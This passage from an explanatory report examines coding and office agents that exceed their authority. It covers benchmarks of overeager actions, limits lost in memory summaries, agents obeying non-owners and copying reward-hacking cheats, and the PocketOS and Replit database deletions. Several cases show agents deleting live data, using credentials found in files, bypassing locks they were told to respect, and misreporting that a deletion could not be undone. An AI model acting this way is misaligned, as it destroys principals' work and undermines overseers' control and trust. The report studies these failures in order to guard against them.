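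Qu and colleagues conclude that an agent given the consent text stops inferring the limits and instead matches its actions against the text. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of research on the security of coding agents, gives the same interpretation. The experiment does not establish this, because an agent that understood and obeyed the text would produce the same results. A human contractor would also make fewer mistakes with a list of permissions. Either way, a test whose prompts spell out the limits can make an agent look more careful than it is with ordinary prompts.

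The size of the effect is uncertain. The 500 main scenarios also varied how clearly the prompt stated the limits, along with four other features. GLM-4.6 in Claude Code overstepped in 14.4 percent of these scenarios when there was no statement of limits, 12.2 percent when the project's README file gave a hint, and 11.8 percent when the limits were explicit. The 2.6-point difference between no statement and an explicit one could easily be due to chance. Qu and colleagues say that varying the other four features dilutes the effect, and that the 76 hand-picked scenarios give an upper bound on it.

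This does not explain why explicit limits reduced the rate to zero in one set but only to 11.8 percent in the other. In one of the main scenarios with explicit limits, GLM-4.6 in OpenHands deleted a file marked "do not delete". Results from the smaller set were also unstable. A second round of MiniMax runs without the consent text gave a rate of 6.6 percent, compared with 21.1 percent in the first.

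### The same model in different harnesses

Each of the four products is a harness that can run different models. Qu and colleagues ran three models in all four, with these rates of overeager runs on the main benchmark:

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
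| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. OpenHands completed 74.8 percent of tasks and Claude Code completed 69.9 percent, so OpenHands did not achieve its low rates by doing less work.

The ranking of the models also depends on the harness. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about twice as often as GLM-4.6, while in Codex CLI it overstepped less than half as often. A company that chose Sonnet as the more cautious model after testing both in Codex CLI would have made the wrong choice for Claude Code. A provider's tests of a model in its own harness are therefore weak evidence of how often the model will overstep in a customer's harness, and a change to the harness is a reason to test again even if the model stays the same.

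The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The result for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code seems to come from far fewer runs than the stated 500. The paper lists 14 firings of critical traps for that combination but reports that 8.8 percent of runs fired at least one, which is possible only if there were about 160 runs or fewer. Even then, the gap between 1.1 and 27.7 percent would be much too large to be due to chance. The faulty race-condition trap also exaggerates the differences. In a repeat of the benchmark with two of the models, it fired in 73 percent of the relevant Claude Code runs and in none of the OpenHands runs. Leaving out those scenarios would lower Claude Code's overall rate from 12.4 to 10.5 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for OpenHands.

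The cause of the gap is also unclear. Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands's low rates to its asking the user before it continues, but they had switched off confirmation prompts in all the harnesses, including OpenHands. The harnesses also differ in their standing instructions and tools, and the experiment did not vary these separately.

Other teams have found harness effects with different tests. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, gave agents routine programming jobs and looked for 11 kinds of misconduct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made unnecessary changes to the computer's setup, such as installing extra packages, in 10 percent of runs in the OpenHands harness and in none in smolagents. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found that one OpenAI model asked the user a question in 31.8 percent of runs in the Codex harness and in 10.5 percent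 in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. They suspect that Codex gives the model a dedicated tool for asking.

### SNARE

The same team then built a second benchmark to provoke more overreach. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five models in each of the four harnesses, with 500 runs per combination. Of the 10,000 runs, 19.51 percent were overeager. Rates ranged from 4.8 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex in Gemini CLI to 57.2 percent for GLM-5 in OpenHands.

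Three changes in method pushed the rate up or could have done so:

- An algorithm kept track of which types of scenario produced the most overreach and gave them more runs, after a guaranteed minimum for each kind. The rate did not rise as the runs went on, so this probably mattered least.
- The team added pressure to the scenarios, with phrases such as "ASAP, demo in 5 minutes" or tempting files such as a command history containing a key.
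- A run now counted as overeager if the agent added or deleted any file unasked, even if no trap fired.

Some runs that SNARE counts as overreach may have been within the authority the user gave. One added phrase, "Feel free to clean up anything else", sounds like permission, but the traps stayed the same. The rule about files also flags additions that the user would have accepted. Qu and colleagues state that 19.51 percent measures how often their method can provoke overreach, not how often it happens in normal use.

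The harness again mattered most, accounting for 56.1 percent of the explained variation between combinations. The model accounted for 20.8 percent, and interactions between the two for 23.1 percent. But the ranking of harnesses reversed. OpenHands, which overstepped least in the first benchmark, had the highest average overstepping rate in the second, at 36.16 percent. Sonnet 4.6 now overstepped in 42.8 percent of OpenHands runs and 19.6 percent of Claude Code runs.

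The new rule about files is a likely reason, since a harness that leaves working files behind would score badly under it. Some model versions and settings had also changed. Together, the two benchmarks are good evidence that the harness matters, but a buyer can't reliably use them to pick the safest one. Which harness ranks as safest depends partly on what the tester counts as out of scope.

### Newer models

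Models newer than Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-4.6 still overstep. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote computer to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job alive.

Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway, and had a language model play the user and the computer from that point on. This made the tests hard to tell apart from real work. They steered each session into three situations and tested three models in each:

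- The user asks only how or why questions. The models changed files anyway in 6 to 31 of 100 sessions, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so most often.
- The agent's login fails, and a colleague's login details sit in a nearby file. The models used them in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions.
- The file that the agent needs to edit is locked. The models got around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions.

Serious overreach was still rare. On a scale from 1 to 10, the three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten sessions got the lowest score. A language model assigned the scores by comparing the agent's actions with what the user had asked for. This method doesn't require listing every boundary beforehand, but the scores depend on how the model interprets what the user wanted.

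The locked file is an ambiguous limit, because a lock can be a deliberate protection or a mistake in the settings. Lim and Neo repeated the test with a line in the project's standing instructions that prohibited editing or unlocking such files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then no longer bypassed the lock in any session, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100. In one of those 13 sessions, it noted the prohibition and reasoned, "I'm told not to modify it, I need to work around it."

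### Who can write all the limits?

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that written limits work. The researchers tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Qwen Code with Qwen 3.7 Max on 128 tasks each, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. With the original requests, Claude Code made out-of-scope changes in 13 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24, even though each product had an automatic checker to approve or block actions. The researchers then added a statement of scope to every request, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to the user and to one named piece of software. None of the 384 repeat runs ended with an out-of-scope change. The limits also helped Claude Code do the job properly, raising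 the share of tasks that ended in the correct final state from 25 to 94 percent.

However, the researchers knew every limit because they wrote these statements from the benchmark's answer key, which told them which actions would count as wrong. They did not test partial or mistaken statements. A real user has no answer key and may miss some limits. The developer with the five files would probably have moved .env.old to safety if she had remembered what was in it.

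Of the 143 out-of-scope actions recorded in the same study, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. A careful person might guess some of these rules, such as leaving colleagues' files alone, but would find it harder to guess that a clean-up covered only one piece of software. This casts some doubt on the counts, because calling such an action unauthorised assumes that the user had a limit in mind and that the agent should have suspected it.

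Ji and colleagues varied the instructions for 69 kinds of operations task, producing 2,208 prompts, while keeping the correct action the same. When the prompt named the exact object to change, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9 percent of the runs in which it acted. When the prompt used a reference that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", the share was only 8.6 percent. Vagueness about the intended action lowered the share less, from 50.9 to 29.4 percent. A user can therefore prevent many mistakes with little effort by naming the file.

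The possible damage made almost no difference to how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0 percent when it would affect a shared or live system. A human assistant would normally be more careful when more was at stake, which is one reason an employer can leave so much unsaid. Ji and colleagues tested older and smaller models, so newer ones may do better.

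General rules can cover cases that nobody foresaw, but they can also stop an agent from doing what the user wants. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* describes 200 programming tasks in which the reported bug no longer existed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. The agents proposed unwanted changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases. Telling agents to reproduce the bug first helped, but agents told to do this also left some partly fixed bugs alone. Do and colleagues argue that better prompts will not solve such problems, because the agents misuse the tools they have. In their tests, giving agents both purpose-built tools and guidelines reduced misconduct by 52 percent in smolagents and 32 percent in OpenHands.

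Another option is to let users set a few broad rules and have the agent ask about everything else. Yan (2026) tested this with 113 non-programmers in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected each action as it came up. Another first set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

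The people with standing rules blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions, by 20.1 percentage points. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions until the agent was already working. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in their group when the agent asked.

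## Persistent memory and other agents: behaviour that changes during use

Suppose the office manager tests her agent in January, and it turns down every twelve-month contract. In April it signs one, although her instruction is the same. She could not have foreseen this from most of the tests described so far, because they started every run from the same prepared state.

Three things can change after a test. The provider can update the model or the harness. The agent's stored context (its notes and summaries of its earlier work) can grow. Its surroundings can change as new people and other agents send it messages or files.

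### Updates by the provider

A new model is the easiest change to find out about, because providers usually announce it. A developer who builds an agent can often keep it on one version of the model. People who use a finished product have less control, because the provider can change the harness without changing the model.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes how three product changes in March and April 2026 made the coding agent worse without altering the model's weights. Users complained for six weeks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4 and introduced a caching bug on March 26. In April it added an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt the quality of the code. Anthropic writes that each change reached different users at different times, and that its own tests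 did not at first reproduce the problems. Customers could tell that something was wrong but had little chance of working out the cause. Their complaints were about quality, but OverEager-Bench suggests that changes to a harness can affect scope as well.

*Anumati* (2026) proposes a consent system for agents that would let services detect when an agent they deal with has been updated. Each record of consent includes a fingerprint computed from the agent's model, tools and settings, and a service can require fresh consent when the fingerprint changes. The fingerprint covers the settings for retrieving stored material but apparently not the material itself, so it would not change when a note is added to the agent's memory.

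### Limits that drop out of a summary

Principals have good reason to want agents with memory. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent that stored feedback on its work succeeded on single attempts 2.6 times as often as one that consulted a fixed set of documents, with no change to the model. But stored context can change which limits an agent follows.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. Her instruction, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, ended with "don't action until I tell you to". Fortune (2026) reports that the same workflow had run safely on a test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was much larger, so the harness compacted the conversation to stay within the model's limit, replacing the earlier text with a summary that left out her instruction. The agent started deleting emails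 and carried on after she told it to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident as an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent a similar inbox and the same kind of restriction, and ran 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before the summary. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in two of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the restriction (8 percent), and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had omitted it (37 percent). When the researchers repeated the restriction straight after the summary, the number of sessions with deletions fell only to 13, perhaps because some summaries had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

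*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of shortening the text from that of losing the limits. Agents never broke their limits when they had the full text or a summary that kept the limits, but the violation rate was 87 percent when the summary omitted them. The rate is high partly because the researchers used situations that had already produced many violations.

Summaries also lose limits more often than goals. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries of real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Forcing the harness to summarise earlier barely changed the task scores of models with very large context windows, so a test that scores only the finished work could easily miss the problem. The summarising methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept 17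 percent of users' restrictions on average. Storing the restrictions separately and adding them back to each summary raised this to over 90 percent.

Yue's trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because the test inbox was too small to trigger a summary. A user can check each summary for missing limits only if the product shows it to her.

### Permissions that nobody gave

Memory can also add permissions. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tested whether ordinary record-keeping would do this without an attacker. One model, the writer, read an organisation's history in stages, updating its notes at each stage from only its previous notes and the new messages. A second model, the executor, then received a request and the notes, but not the history. A program that neither model could see kept the correct list of permissions.

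In one example, an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a vendor, then limits this to lunches. The company's purchasing system later lists the vendor under lunches and reception refreshments. The listing doesn't authorize any purchases, but the writer adds reception refreshments to the stored permission. The executor then places a $6,000 order for them.

When writers updated structured records in stages, executors carried out 26.6 percent of unauthorised requests in procurement, 10.5 percent in cybersecurity and 45.9 percent in finance. When writers saw the whole history at once, the rate was at most 1.5 percent in each area. To confirm the cause, the researchers took cases where the notes contained a false permission and ran the same request with those notes and with corrected ones. The executor carried out the unauthorised act in 99.0 percent of trials with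 the false notes and in 1 of 390 with the corrected notes.

The experiment provides less evidence about how often this happens in real offices. The histories were synthetic, and half of the requests were near misses, which differed from a permitted request in one detail. The researchers also used only executors that had followed correct notes without error, so it is unsurprising that these models followed false notes too.

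In agency law, Sam's actual authority depends on what Rachael said and did. The executor, however, knew what the approver had said only through notes that the approver had not written. In a further test, the writer treated the agent's own activity log as evidence of permission. It created 171 permission records that cited only the log, compared with 4 in a control group that received neutral messages. The main result was lost work. The executor carried out a smaller share of permitted requests than in the control group, by 14.3 percentage points, while unauthorised acts rose by less than three points.

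Rebuilding the notes from the full history every three stages reduced unauthorised acts to below 7 percent in every area, but the writer had to read up to three times as much text, and false permissions could return in later updates. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that an agent can also hold a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, usually with no mechanism to detect the lapse.

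### Harmless notes

Notes in an agent's memory can affect what it does even if they contain nothing about permissions. This effect is hard to measure in ordinary use because the work changes as the memory grows. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent with memory on an Enron employee's mailbox. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated over time, but they also accumulated for an agent without memory because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

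The researchers therefore saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and ran the same 40 requests against each copy. They counted a violation only if the agent with memory committed it, the agent without memory did not, and they could trace the unsafe content to the memory. With most memory designs, the violation rate rose as the history grew. On simulated office work, it reached 30 to 50 percent for designs that searched widely through old material, but often stayed between 10 and 20 percent for one that favoured recent material. These rates come from requests that had caused trouble in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

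One of the failures could have put the principal in a difficult position with a third party. The agent had processed two authorised emails offering one employee £15,000 in severance and another £25,000. Its memory combined the two amounts into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which nobody had approved.

Personal preferences can also affect unrelated work. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), Dabas, Jeong and colleagues gave eight models memories such as a user's habit of skimming novels, then a professional task such as merging a product catalogue. Between 38 and 83 percent of the critical settings moved to worse values, such as a quick check instead of a thorough one, compared with 5 to 12 percent with neutral memories. The researchers had refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so the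 figures describe a worst case.

An office manager can often read her agent's notes, since some products keep them in plain text files. The notes show her what the agent has stored, but not how it affects the agent's behaviour. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that a suspicious note may have no effect and that the way to find out is to repeat the task with that note neutralised. The note from March about thin paper looks harmless, but she would have to run April's order with and without it to see whether it changed the purchase.

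### Instructions from people other than the principal

Suppliers, colleagues and strangers can all email instructions to the office agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this in a live setting. They gave six agents email accounts, chat, files and a memory that the agents could rewrite. Each agent had an owner, who corresponds to the principal. For two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to make them fail.

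The agents carried out most harmless-looking requests from people who were not their owners, including many that did nothing for the owner. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number that appeared in an email, then disclosed it by passing on the whole message.

Memory made some of these failures worse. One agent recognised an impostor posing as its owner, but accepted the same impostor in a new conversation, where it had no record of the first attempt. The agent had also saved a link to a set of rules that a non-owner could edit. When that person later added rules, the agent followed them and removed people from the chat server.

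Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. The agents' standing instructions named their owner, but they had no reliable way to check who was giving an order. They did refuse some requests, including one to forge an email and another to alter stored messages. The study used an early prototype with few restrictions and aimed to find failures, not to estimate how common they are.

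*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on conflicting instructions from an operator, a configuration file, a user, a tool result and a saved note. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either one. When the instructions were in separate messages, the share fell to between 23 and 63 percent. The order of the instructions and whether they shared a message therefore strongly affected which one the models followed, regardless of who gave them. At most 2.92 percent of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged. Many of the conflicts were over minor matters, such as how to format a name, and closed-weight models may behave differently. But leading models also did poorly in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues,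 2026), with about 40 percent accuracy on conflicts involving up to 12 levels of authority.

A principal can find out who is able to send her agent messages and can shorten that list, but she cannot easily tell which message the agent will follow when messages conflict, and it will rarely tell her that it had to choose. Stricter loyalty can also make an agent less useful to its principal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested agents that represent one party while talking to another, and the methods that reduced leaks of the principal's information also made agents refuse more of the principal's legitimate requests.

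### Cheating that spreads between agents

Other agents can change an agent's behaviour without giving it any instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, though about 80 percent of the agents used the same model. Reward hacking is getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited getting around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

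Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison alone does not establish the cause. The records seem to have come from live teams, whose members all worked on the same problem, and some problems may be easier to cheat on than others. An agent and its teammate might both cheat because their problem is easy to cheat on, without either influencing the other.

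Vaid dealt with this by writing the records himself. He kept the model, rule and problems the same and changed only the record's contents. One accepted cheat in the record raised the share of cheating agents from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Because Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat, the agents' own tendencies cannot explain the difference. He also fixed the sample sizes, main outcomes and predictions before each experiment, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

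Other experiments changed only the label. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when an added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer assigned the labels, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that an accepted label works as permission and that the code also shows agents a method, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats. Of 68 lone agents told that code passing the tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such statement. The written rule still prohibited cheating, so those 30 agents were treating whatever the system would accept as authorised.

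To test how far cheating could spread from a single agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and left all the work unlabelled. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

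Whether an agent copies cheats also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a buyer can't use the brand to predict whether a model will cheat.

Agents carried the habit of cheating over to new work mainly within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a second problem, even with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent respectively.

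Similar behaviour has appeared outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that found false proofs in a shared library of accepted work. Influence is harder to establish in such cases. In another incident, some agents found a message board with cheating advice, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that they were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

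Agents can also make each other more careful. In one of Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest teammate cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent moved a file for a stranger and another refused. After the two compared their records, the first wrote that it would stop complying with such requests.

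The principal could not have learned any of this by testing her agent alone. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during tests. The office manager could arrange this for the agents in her own office, but she cannot include the future work of other companies' agents.

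## The PocketOS database deletion: technical access without authority

The office manager can't be certain what her agent will do, but she can restrict what it can do, or have a person or program check each action first. Neither safeguard worked at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live customer database in about nine seconds.

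The agent was Cursor, a coding product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Most of the public account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted on X the following day. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, gave its account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The two accounts agree on the central facts. A few days later, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted that the outlet had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

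### From a login problem to a deleted database

PocketOS had the agent working on a routine task in staging, its test environment. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that its login details were not the ones the system expected. Up to this point it was acting within its authority. Programming often involves sorting out login problems, and a human developer would also have looked into this one.

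The agent then tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway's servers. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and implied authority is unlikely to cover one, since repairing a login rarely requires deleting storage. Implied authority would be more plausible if the volume had held only test data, because developers sometimes wipe and rebuild test systems. The agent may have assumed that it did. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked.

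PocketOS had also given the agent written rules. The one the agent quoted afterwards prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is a program that keeps a project's version history, so the rule did not literally cover deleting a storage volume, although the reason for it plainly applied.

The agent's apologetic explanation, which headlines called a confession, is weak evidence of why it deleted the database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation. An agent asked angrily about a missing database will probably apologize whatever caused the deletion.

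To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that software sends with a request to prove that it has permission. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services, and writes that he had no idea it could also delete storage. Because the system let the agent read the file and use the token, the agent had technical permission to delete the volume, but finding the token did not give it the authority to do so.

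The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, without requiring confirmation. The volume held the live production database, and the backups that Railway stored with it disappeared too. Railway's website protected people from mistaken deletions by giving them 48 hours to change their mind, but this protection did not cover requests from programs. Abdelwahab explains that those requests had always run immediately because developers' scripts relied on that.

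The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the missing data by April 27. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said this took 30 minutes once he was in contact with Crane, according to Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

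### What the companies could have foreseen

Anthropic knew that its model sometimes behaved this way, though nobody could have predicted this particular deletion. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal incident in which an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching settings files for other tokens without asking. It adds that Anthropic had documented such overeager behaviour in the system card, or published report, for Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using.

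Crane argues that Cursor and Railway had warnings too. He lists earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. He also writes that Railway's users had been requesting narrower tokens for years. PocketOS could have foreseen less. It knew it had left a token in a file, but apparently didn't know how much the token could do. It had paid for a leading model and written safety rules partly to avoid worrying about such things, and Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected."

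Who should bear the loss is a separate question, and the parties disagreed about it. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and contacted lawyers. Cooper said the customer had given a "rogue customer AI" a token with full permissions. Brinsa (2026), a consultant, objects in the commentary *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access that people had given it. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that he would keep resisting talk that treats AI tools as people. Ferguson's remarks have no legal force, and they concerned systems that had followed someone's instructions, unlike the agent at PocketOS.

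### Replit: an instruction that forbade the act

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out an agent from Replit, a platform for building software, when the agent deleted his project's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The project was under a code freeze at the time. Analytics India Magazine describes a file of instructions for the agent, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the relevant line, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." The agent later said it had seen an empty database and assumed its command would be safe.

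Authority is easier to judge in Lemkin's case than at PocketOS. Lemkin had expressly forbidden the act, as Rachael had with Sam's battery orders, so we don't need to infer what a careful developer would have taken for granted. But the prohibition did not prevent the act, because the agent still had access to the live database and nothing in the system enforced the freeze.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes, so he could have known that recovery was possible. An agent's report on its own mistake is therefore a poor basis for deciding what to do next.

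Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said that it "should never be possible". Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically and worked on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Both measures replace an instruction with a technical limit. When PocketOS's database was deleted nine months later, the company already had a separate test environment, but the separation failed because the agent could reach a token that worked in both environments. In September 2026, Fadilpašić reported another deletion in *'I broke something'*, in which a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

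### Least privilege and the scope of a token

Security engineers have long recommended giving each program only the access its task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces this principle, known as least privilege, to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder.

Whoever creates a token has to set its limits at that time. The server keeps a record of what each token covers. When a request arrives, the server checks that the token covers it and then carries it out. The server cannot determine why the sender wants the action done, so the token in PocketOS's file worked as well for the agent as it would have for Crane.

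Abdelwahab describes three kinds of Railway token. An account token covers everything the customer has, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project or a single environment within it, such as staging. Outside apps can use a separate system in which the user grants individual permissions. PocketOS had an account token. Crane had complained that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab contradicts part of this, but he concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

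Even a project token might not have prevented the deletion. These tokens differ in how much of the account they cover, and Abdelwahab mentions no setting that would let one change domains but not delete volumes. If Crane needed the token to change his live service's domains, it had to cover the live environment, which also contained the volume. Crane wants all such companies to let customers limit tokens by operation, which would have allowed the domain changes but blocked the deletion.

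#### Why open-ended tasks resist narrow limits

Changing domains is a fixed job, so a developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's work is harder to list. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that least privilege depends on knowing a program's function, whereas a language model "represents all possible programs at once". Keeping an office stocked with printer paper might involve comparing prices, emailing a supplier, paying an invoice or tracking down a lost delivery, and nobody knows beforehand which tasks a given month will require. If a developer grants too little access, the agent gets stuck partway through. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that this tempts developers to give agents broad tools and credentials from the start.

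Beyond the choice of tools, the same paper argues for limits on the details of each action, such as the recipient or amount, on how much data comes back, and on what an agent may pass to a helper agent. These limits can still differ from what the principal wants. Suppose the office's bank caps the agent's card at $200 a month. The cap would stop the $540 bulk order, which the manager might have welcomed, but allow the first $150 payment on the twelve-month contract.

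Software may be able to set narrower permissions than people have had time to set. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the task. The paper concludes from its tests that this is feasible, and adds that even a more capable agent cannot misuse a credential that isn't available to it.

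That argument is sound, but it would have protected PocketOS only if the company had also restricted which files the agent could read. PocketOS never issued the Railway token to the agent. The agent found it while working on something else. A program that sets permissions also has to interpret the request, including what the principal has implied. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) warns that this interpretation can be too narrow or too broad, and proposes that an agent's authority should be able to change during a task. Agents also do not reliably keep to the least access they need. In a 544-scenario test that the paper cites, 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 percent of the time.

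#### Making deletion reversible

Railway's main fix, announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion made by a program, as they already could for deletions made on the website. The fix did not require anyone to guess what an agent would need. The agent could still request the deletion, but a single request could no longer destroy the data.

This works better for stored data than for most of what an AI agent does. A supplier may not agree to cancel a contract, and nobody can unsend an email. PocketOS got its data back, but only after the rental firms had spent a Saturday without their bookings.

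### Asking a person

The other remedy is to check each action before it happens. Claude Code originally asked its users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approved 97 percent, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

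Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39 percent of Claude's proposed plans, compared with 3 percent of individual actions. This suggests that people pay more attention to plans, though a plan also leaves more room for differences of taste.

Crane sees the same weakness in the tools around the agent. "Every tool we've built is for a human in the loop," he told ABC News. He wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. A person would then have had to confirm the PocketOS deletion, though they might have done so without reading the request carefully if they got dozens a day.

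### Asking a classifier

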